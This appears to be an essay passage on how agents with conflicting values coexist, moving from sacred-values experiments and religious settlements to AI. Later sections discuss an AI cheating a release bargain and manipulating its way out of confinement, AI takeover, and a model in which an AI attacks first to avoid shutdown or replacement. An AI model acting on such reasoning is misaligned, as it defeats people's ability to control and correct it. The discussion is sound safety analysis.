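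When *h* is above 1, both people welcome a deal only if both lose from it. If *h* is 2 and each burns one unit of the other's crops, each loses 1 but gains 2 from the other's loss, so both feel better off by 1. A pact to ruin each other would therefore count as cooperation if people's preferences were the only standard. Chang explains that Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his measure of social welfare, arguing that general goodwill towards someone cannot oblige us to help them hurt a third person.

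Revealing one's preferences to a hostile party can be dangerous as well as useless. Brer Rabbit survived only because Brer Fox did not know what Brer Rabbit liked. Separate spheres protect people from hostile neighbours without requiring them to explain what would hurt them, as long as someone enforces the borders.

People sometimes pay to make others worse off. In a 2001 experiment, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants destroy one another's winnings at a cost to themselves, and most did. Some participants had received unearned extra money, so anger at unfairness may partly explain this. Someone who only wants to correct an unfair advantage may stop once it is gone, unlike someone who enjoys the harm itself.

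### Values that are not for sale

Some people refuse to trade something because they regard it as sacred. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) studied this in 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All of them opposed the compromises described to them. Some were also moral absolutists, who rejected any trade-off over the issue however great the benefit to their people. About 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel, and 54% of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

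Two of the six experiments used hypothetical peace deals that would have created two states. Each participant responded to one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random.

| | Offered to settlers | Offered to Palestinian students |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic deal** | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| **With money** | The United States also pays Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family 1,000 dollars a year for ten years |
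| **With a symbolic concession** | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return | Israel also declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit reduced opposition among people who opposed the compromise but were not absolutists, as economists would expect. Absolutists became angrier and expressed more support for violent opposition when the deal included money or, in some of the experiments, a promise of a peaceful and prosperous life. They became less hostile when the other side gave up something sacred. Among the absolutist students, this concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, which would reduce a 50% share feeling that way to about 34%. Among the absolutist settlers, it reduced the odds of strong support for a violent response by three quarters.

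Ginges and colleagues found no sign that symbolic concessions made participants more confident that the deal would succeed, which suggests that the concessions don't work by convincing people that the other side will keep its word. The material incentive may have backfired because trying to buy a holy place implies that it has a price. Someone only pretending to be an absolutist would have a reason to complain about every deal, but no obvious reason to complain more about the richer one.

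A mediator who doesn't know which opponents are absolutists risks angering them by offering money. Among the settlers, the same payment would have softened the opposition of roughly half and angered the rest. A symbolic concession avoids this danger but requires more knowledge than an ordinary trade, because the mediator has to find out what each side holds sacred and which words would count as giving it up. In interviews in 2006, a Hamas spokesman asked for an Israeli apology for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return, and a former Israeli general wanted Hamas to recognise Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

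### How far the finding extends

Later work by the same researchers supports the same conclusion. Scott Atran, one of the four behind the experiments, reported in a 2018 Library of Social Science article that offers of money or safety can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, he and Robert Axelrod, who had organised the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, added interviews with leaders to the surveys of the public. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review of behavioural and brain studies, warns that programmes that try to buy off committed extremists could backfire. Atran took part in most of this research, so it is weaker confirmation than the list of countries suggests.

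Some psychologists had called such values "pseudosacred" because people in earlier laboratory experiments, mostly North American students, readily relaxed them when the potential losses or gains were large enough. Ginges and colleagues thought this was because the dilemmas were unrealistic and the students had little at stake. But their own deals were also hypothetical, and they measured what people said about violence rather than what they did.

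*Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* shows that costs can change some minds even in this conflict. Information about losses influenced Israelis more than information about gains, and a concrete threat to the country's democracy could shift the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. This is compatible with the earlier results because democracy was another value these people cared about. Ginges and colleagues also note that people can weigh one sacred value against another.

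### Two accounts of a lasting peace

A society that divides life into separate spheres also needs its members to respect the boundaries between them. Rawls and the philosopher John Gray disagreed about why people with different values would keep respecting them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same basic political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Protestant might support freedom of religion because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because people should think for themselves.

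Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps because it would not gain by breaking it. Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), defended modus vivendi as the better aim. Like Berlin, he thought that ultimate values conflict, and he argued that people who share a principle such as liberty will still disagree about what it requires. He held that institutions should help different ways of life coexist, within limits that exclude things like genocide and torture, and that people can renegotiate the terms as their interests change.

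Both accounts predict peace while the balance of power stays the same, but they differ once it shifts. Rawls expected people who sincerely accepted the principles to keep to them even if their own group came to dominate. Under a modus vivendi, the terms should change with the balance of power, but not immediately. Suppose Fearon's two states, which would each lose 20 dollars by fighting, have agreed to take 50 dollars each. If one side's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 60%, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 dollars to it, which is less than the 50 it already gets, so the old split still holds. The stronger side has a reason to demand more only when its chance exceeds 70%. The weaker side may then give way without a war, though probably not if the thing in dispute is sacred to it.

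### What happened when power shifted

The Edict of Nantes of 1598 is a reasonable test. It ended decades of religious war in France by giving Protestants limited rights of worship, and the king also let them keep garrisons in many fortified towns. They had lost these strongholds by 1629, after royal troops took La Rochelle. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, and some 200,000 Protestants fled the country. Rawls would expect this of a truce without shared principles. But Protestants kept their right to worship for more than fifty years after they lost the power to defend it, so the balance of power alone doesn't explain the timing of the revocation.

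A modus vivendi can also last longer if its rules make changes in power less important. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 generally kept the public religion of each German territory as it had been in 1624. Saxony remained Lutheran when its Elector became a Catholic in 1697. In the imperial assembly, Catholics and Protestants could deal with religious matters separately, so neither could outvote the other. The settlement did not protect everyone, and in 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants. Its main rules still lasted until shortly before the empire ended in 1806, although few of the people who made them believed in religious freedom as a principle.

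Lebanon's leaders agreed in 1943 to share power between Christians and Muslims, with six Christian seats in parliament for every five Muslim ones. The ratio reflected the 1932 census, the country's last official one. By the time civil war broke out in 1975, Muslims were probably the majority, and many of them wanted new terms. The agreement that helped to end the war gave the two groups equal numbers of seats. Palestinian armed groups and foreign intervention also contributed to the war, but the arrangement seems to have been less stable because its terms could not change with the population.

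People can also make coexistence easier by hiding what offends others. The historian Benjamin Kaplan described in *Divided by Faith* (2007) how Catholics in the Dutch Republic held services in churches concealed behind the fronts of ordinary houses. Their neighbours often knew, but could behave as if they did not. Nobody had to change their beliefs, and those who objected to Catholic worship did not have to see it.

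Surveys give some support to Gray's doubts about shared principles. In 1978, John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus asked Americans to name the political group they liked least. About half would have let that group make a speech in their city, and about a third would have let it hold a public rally. Sullivan and his colleagues suggested that this intolerance did limited damage because people named many different groups, so no single group faced everyone's hostility. If so, part of the peace came from how dislikes were spread rather than from a consensus. But Rawls was describing a just society that does not yet exist, so a survey of an actual one cannot refute him.

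He also thought a truce could develop into a consensus, as people grew up under institutions that worked and came to value them for their own sake. The Catholic Church offers some evidence. In the nineteenth century, popes condemned religious freedom as a general principle. In 1965, after many Catholics had lived for generations in countries that practised it, the Second Vatican Council endorsed it on the Church's own grounds, arguing that human dignity requires it. Spain, where Catholics were by far the strongest group, then passed a law in 1967 that gave other religions more freedom. Franco's government may also have wanted a better reputation abroad, but it was not responding to any increase in the power of Spanish Protestants.

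## Friendliness towards agents one does not need or understand

A modus vivendi lasts only while neither side can crush the other with little loss to itself. Suppose two states can again split 100 dollars or fight over it, but one is now certain to win and would lose only 1 dollar by fighting. War is worth 99 dollars to that state, so it will refuse any split that leaves the other more than 1 dollar. Both would still gain by avoiding war, but the stronger state can demand almost everything.

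Most of the other mechanisms also depend on some balance of power. If a weak agent cannot retaliate, reciprocity gives a strong one no reason to keep its promises. Courts and norms help only if someone can enforce them against the stronger party. In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak to resist or retaliate. He thought common humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that the rules of justice and property would not apply to them.

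Historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how French colonists and Algonquian peoples around the North American Great Lakes often misunderstood each other's customs. They still found shared ways to trade, form alliances and settle killings, because neither could get what it wanted by force. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer needed the Algonquians as allies and could increasingly dictate terms to them.

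### Good reasoning is not kindness

Some people have hoped that a very powerful AI would spare humanity because it reasons well about cooperation. In newer decision theories, an agent takes into account how its choice is connected to those of agents who reason as it does or can predict it. Two such agents can both cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, much as two copies of the same open-source program can. These people hope that even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would leave humanity a few stars as its side of a bargain.

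The AI researcher Nate Soares argued in 2022 that this misunderstands why such agents cooperate, which is to get more of what they want. An AI of this kind would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would do the same whatever the AI did. Soares thinks people would usually be in the same position as the rock.

Suppose people have confined an AI to one computer and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They release it with probability *a* if it would later keep the bargain and with probability *b* if it would not. Once released, the AI gets half the universe if it keeps the bargain and all of it if it cheats. It has a reason to be trustworthy only if *a*/2 > *b*, so people must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. If they can't tell the two apart and release it because a 50% chance of half the universe sounds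 attractive, *a* and *b* are equal and the AI does better by cheating.

To make the bargain work, people would have to understand how the AI will make decisions long after it has become far more capable than they are. They would also have to specify what they want done with their half. Soares thinks that anyone who could do both could build an AI that was good to people without any bargain. He also expects that a real AI would manipulate its way out.

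The condition is easier to meet if the AI has to give up less. Soares estimates that one star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so the AI would need only a tiny chance that its honesty had affected its release. He replies that the AI could study the people who released it until it was almost certain that they could not have told whether it was honest. Odds of 10²⁴ to one correspond to the evidence from about 80 coin tosses. Reaching that certainty is the most speculative step in his argument, since the AI would also have to be that sure of its own reasoning. His main point does not depend on this step. He argues that a better decision theory can help an agent get what it wants but does not make it want anything for others.

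### Would an AI care a little?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that bargaining may fail but thinks an AI might well care about people slightly. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he pointed out that humans give some weight to the preferences of creatures with no power over them. He estimated that people would together use far more than a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of weak agents. Even a trillionth might be enough, since a trillionth of the reachable universe contains a trillion star systems, based on Soares's estimate of the size of a star system.

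Christiano gives several reasons why an AI might care that much:

- Human minds contain many partly independent preferences, and a mind with a great many of them has many chances of including some concern for others.
- Such slight concern costs an agent almost nothing, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it.
- Developers train AI systems to imitate people, who are sometimes kind, and to behave in ways that people like.

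Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness depended on a series of accidents, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict other people. Christiano replied that if many separate causes can each make a mind kinder, other minds will probably have some of them too. Humans are also the only minds this capable so far, and they turned out somewhat kind. One example is weak evidence, but Christiano thinks it is enough that no one should be nearly certain other minds will be unkind.

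Soares answered that there are many ways to care about the preferences of weaker agents and that most of them would not give people a good future. For example, an AI might grant foolish wishes that ruin the people who make them. He also doubted that humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. If he could spend five dollars on satisfying the preferences of fish, he would rather spend it on turning them into creatures that understand friendship. Christiano thought ordinary kindness avoids this, because someone who wants to help and finds that the beneficiaries hate the plan will try something else or leave them alone.

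Others in the debate raised different doubts. One said they wished chickens well but would not mind a future without any. Another asked why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano agreed that an AI's preferences about people might conflict with what people want. He claimed only that complete indifference is less likely than Soares and Yudkowsky suggest, and he still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

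Much depends on what an AI would have to give up to leave people alone. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI controlled only the Sun and devoted a millionth of its energy to kindness, that would be more than 2,000 times what Earth receives, but a trillionth would be less than 1% of it. If the AI already controlled many other stars, a trillionth of its total energy could easily be enough. But an AI would not want to spare Earth's sunlight merely because the sacrifice was small. Yudkowsky observed in 2024 that a man with 170 billion dollars will not give a stranger 77 dollars just because that is a similarly small share of his wealth.

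People's treatment of animals gives evidence for both sides. They protect some wild animals at their own expense, but they also farm animals in ways that cause great suffering, because this makes food cheaper. Slight concern for weaker agents may protect them only when they do not occupy something useful to stronger ones.

### Making peace pay

People would not have to rely on a powerful AI's kindness if it could gain more by trading with them than by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could make trade the better option. At present, an AI is its owner's property. If it shares 40% of the owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to replace it. A capable AI would expect this and have a reason to attack first, which would give people a reason to attack before it did.

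Their model treats people and AIs as two players, each of whom can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each would get if both ignored each other.

A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also see little use in giving AIs only a right not to be shut down. People would lose whatever the AIs gained, so they would be tempted to withdraw the right later. People who expected AIs to grow stronger would also have a reason to attack while they still could.

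They propose that AIs should instead be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Without courts, a single exchange like this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it, but a side that breaks it alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If courts make anyone who breaks the agreement pay compensation, both sides do best to keep it and get 3 each.

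| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People trade** | 0, 5,000 | 3 each per deal |

An attack ends the game, but trade can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful partner. As in silent trade, neither side has to know why the other wants what it buys.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. With their payoffs, however, even slight impatience can mean that no number of deals is enough. If each deal counts 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, each deal has to count more than 99.94% as much as the one before. Larger deals would lower this threshold, but the result is less robust than Salib and Goldstein suggest.

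Fear can also prevent peace between patient players. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 in the long run and the AI thinks people will attack with probability *q*. It expects 6,000(1 − *q*) from trading and 5,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q* from attacking, so it trades only if *q* is below 1/2. If trade is worth 10,000, it trades as long as *q* is below 5/6. Each side therefore needs some idea of how much the other values future trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest that granting rights would itself signal that people intend to cooperate.

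The evidence that trade encourages peace comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious violence in Indian towns with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, neither side could do everything the other could at lower cost.

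### When people have nothing left to sell

Trade can continue for some time even if AIs become better than people at every task. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers and never has enough computer chips. Suppose controlling a robot to repair a server uses computing time that could have found ten primes. The AI might instead have a person do the repair in exchange for medical advice that takes as much computing time as finding two. Both gain, even though the robot would do the repair faster.

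The arrangement breaks down if people need whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of electricity rather than chips, and a person's food and heating use more energy than a robot does, the AI will do the repair itself and have a reason to seize the person's power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but hope that a very capable AI would remove the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and so need human labour for longer.

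But even if people can still do useful work, they may not be able to live on what it earns. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull things, but most were no longer worth feeding because machines had replaced them. People are better off than horses were because they own property and can live on it for a while, provided the AI keeps respecting ownership.

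Rights might even help an AI reach the point where it no longer needs people, since it could use its earnings to buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI strong enough to threaten people, but not to defeat them without risk, would attack immediately if it had no rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. This is true in their model, which assumes payoffs that make war the best choice. If people could control such an AI for years without giving it rights, granting rights might create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein would refuse AIs the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

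In a Guardian interview, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calls giving AIs any rights a huge mistake, because people might no longer be allowed to shut the systems down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the interview and replies that human rights law already balances different people's rights against each other. Bengio's objection also applies to part of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because an AI that could sue over its destruction would be harder to shut down legally.

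### Four ways to help a stranger

An agent may care about others and still harm them because it doesn't know what they want. Suppose Anna sees a stranger, Bo, carrying boxes along a corridor towards a closed door. She could help him in several ways, and each requires different knowledge.

| Approach | What Anna does | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Treat him as herself | Takes a box, as she would want someone to do for her | Whether he is like her |
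| Infer what he wants | Sees that he is heading for the lift and calls it | How his movements reflect his aims |
| Respect his boundaries | Leaves the boxes alone and keeps out of his way | What belongs to him |
| Widen his options | Opens the door | Where he could go with it open or shut |

The first approach, projecting one's own preferences onto others, led Anna to send Bo tea he had no use for, but it still works better than chance among similar people. In 1977 Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought 62% of others would agree, while those who refused thought only 33% would. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that such projection can be reasonable. If Anna has no idea how common a taste is, and considers every share of the population equally likely, then having the taste herself should raise her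 estimate of the chance that the next person shares it from 1/2 to 2/3. This works only if she and the other person come from the same population, so an AI's need for electricity and spare parts is poor evidence of what people need.

### Reading wants from behaviour

When projection is unreliable, an agent can infer what others want from what they do. Suppose Anna thinks that Bo is equally likely to want the lift or the stairs, and that each step he takes has an 80% chance of being towards the one he wants. If he takes one step towards the lift, she should think there is an 80% chance that he wants it. After a second, the probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

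*Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents whose partners have hidden or undefined rewards. The agent estimates which rewards would explain a partner's past behaviour. It then draws on strategies it has already learned for different goals, so it does not have to retrain for each new partner. Zhang and colleagues prove that learning from the inferred rewards can lead to the best strategy for working with a partner. In their tests, the method significantly improved teamwork with a wide range of partners, including some whose rewards changed over time.

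Behaviour is ambiguous, however, unless the observer knows how well someone pursues their aims. A person who loses every game of chess may be a poor player trying to win or an excellent one trying to lose. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observers cannot resolve this ambiguity by watching for longer or by choosing the simplest explanation of what they see. They need assumptions about the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. When people observe each other, they get many of these assumptions from shared experience, which someone observing an alien or an AI might not have.

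People's actions depend on what they are able to do as well as on what they want. Bo may be carrying his boxes to the lift because his landlord has evicted him. If Anna concludes that he wants to leave and calls the lift, she helps the landlord.

### Leaving others alone

An agent that cannot tell what others want can at least avoid interfering with them. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, even when those agents have no power. ("Clippy" is an AI that wants only to make paperclips.) A nice agent does not kill or enslave others, and it helps them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice, but it does not have to adopt their aims.

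Carlsmith separates the fear that an AI will kill people and take their property from the fear that it will lawfully gain so much influence that the future contains little that people value. People often combine the two. To show the difference, he imagines law-abiding people who like making paperclips and fill their own garages and warehouses with them, harming nobody. A liberal society has no more reason to stop them than to stop people who collect stamps. If they gradually came to own most of the galaxies by honest trade, he would consider the result a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder or theft.

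In 2022, the researcher Andrew Critch tried to define boundaries that would apply to cells and countries as well as people. He distinguishes an agent's inside from the surface through which it senses and acts. Its boundary is intact to the extent that the outside world affects the inside only through that surface. Critch measures a breach by how much knowing the present state of the outside helps an observer predict the next state of the inside, when the observer already knows the present state of the inside and the surface. He also suggests that agents who disagree could start bargaining from the outcome in which each leaves the other alone.

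A measure like Critch's can detect that something has crossed a boundary but not whether the crossing was welcome, so it cannot distinguish a surgeon's knife from a mugger's. Someone also has to decide where boundaries lie when custom does not settle it. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory and whether a society may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor people who would rather make staples. Parents have authority over their children but may not torture them at home, and he thinks the owner of a computer should likewise not be allowed to torture digital minds on it. He accepts that drawing these lines probably requires specific human values. An agent that shares none of those values may therefore draw the lines differently.

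Respect for boundaries can also allow neglect. An agent that only keeps out of everyone's way does not pull a drowning child out of a lake. Carlsmith's concept of niceness therefore includes help that requires little sacrifice, but an agent that helps again faces the problem of finding out what others want.

### Measuring options

A helper who doesn't know someone's goal may be able to make many possible goals easier to reach. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this ability called empowerment, which is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states. In symbols, it is

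*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*),

where *s* is the present state, *A* is an action or series of actions, and *S*′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could randomise its actions. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much an observer who sees the later state learns about what the agent did.

If actions always have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose Bo can reach four rooms when a door is shut and eight when it is open. Opening the door raises his empowerment from 2 bits to 3, regardless of which room he wants.

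When results are uncertain, the measure counts only what he can control. A switch that turns a lamp on or off correctly 90% of the time gives him about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the lamp turns on and off at random regardless of the switch, the switch gives him 0 bits.

Christoph Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that robots could protect people's empowerment instead of following Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. A dead person can do nothing, so a robot that tried to protect people's empowerment would have a reason to keep them alive even without a separate rule against killing.

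### Helpers that do not know the goal

In 2021 Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques tested a simpler version of this idea on learning programs. One program pursued a goal, and a second, the helper, did not know the goal but received rewards for increasing the number of states the first could reach. In three simulated environments, the first program's success depended on help such as opening a door or keeping pursuers away. The helpers did about as well as programs trained directly to cooperate, and sometimes better. The environments were small, however, and having more options in them usually did help the first program.

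In more complicated settings, there are too many possible futures to count. Vivek Myers and colleagues addressed this in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant learns compact representations of which futures tend to follow from a situation, both with and without knowledge of the person's next action. If knowing the action makes the future much easier to predict, the person has a lot of influence. The assistant tries to create such situations without estimating what the person wants. It did better than earlier empowerment methods in a grid world with obstacles. Myers and colleagues also applied it to Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. They used simulated people, so the results do not show how real people would feel about such help.

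This approach avoids the mistakes of reward inference but treats many unwanted possibilities as valuable. Opening a row of eight empty cupboards for someone who can already reach eight rooms raises the number of reachable states from 8 to 16. This adds one bit, the same as opening the door for Bo, even though the cupboards may be useless to him and the door may lead to his medicine. A designer can leave the cupboards out of the list of states, but only by deciding in advance that they do not matter.

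People also sometimes want fewer options. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, a person trying to stop drinking may ask an assistant to lock the liquor cabinet. If this leaves seven reachable states out of eight, the person's empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 2.8, so an assistant that only maximized empowerment would refuse. It might also discourage someone from signing a long contract or starting a family, because these commitments limit later choices.

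### One person's door

When Anna opens the door for Bo, it may block Cem's way through a side passage. If Cem could reach eight rooms before and only four afterwards, his empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2, while Bo's rises from 2 to 3. An assistant that measures only Bo's options will open the door and count that as a success.

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) examined this problem in grid worlds that contained an assistant, the person it served and a bystander. Assistants that learned to increase the empowerment of the person they served could greatly reduce the bystander's control and rewards, even though they had not been trained to harm anyone. Assistants that tried to increase both people's empowerment together did less damage to the bystander, but the person they served received less reward.

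A joint measure also needs a rule for combining people's options. If the assistant adds up the bits, it has no reason to prefer the door open or shut, because the total is five either way. Adding bits amounts to multiplying the numbers of reachable states, which are 4 and 8 in both cases. Protecting whoever has fewer options also gives a tie, since that person has 2 bits whether the door is open or shut. If the open door left Cem only two rooms, the total would fall to four bits, and an assistant using either rule would keep the door shut. It would do this even if Bo needed his medicine and Cem was happy to stay where he was, because it would not know what either of them wanted.
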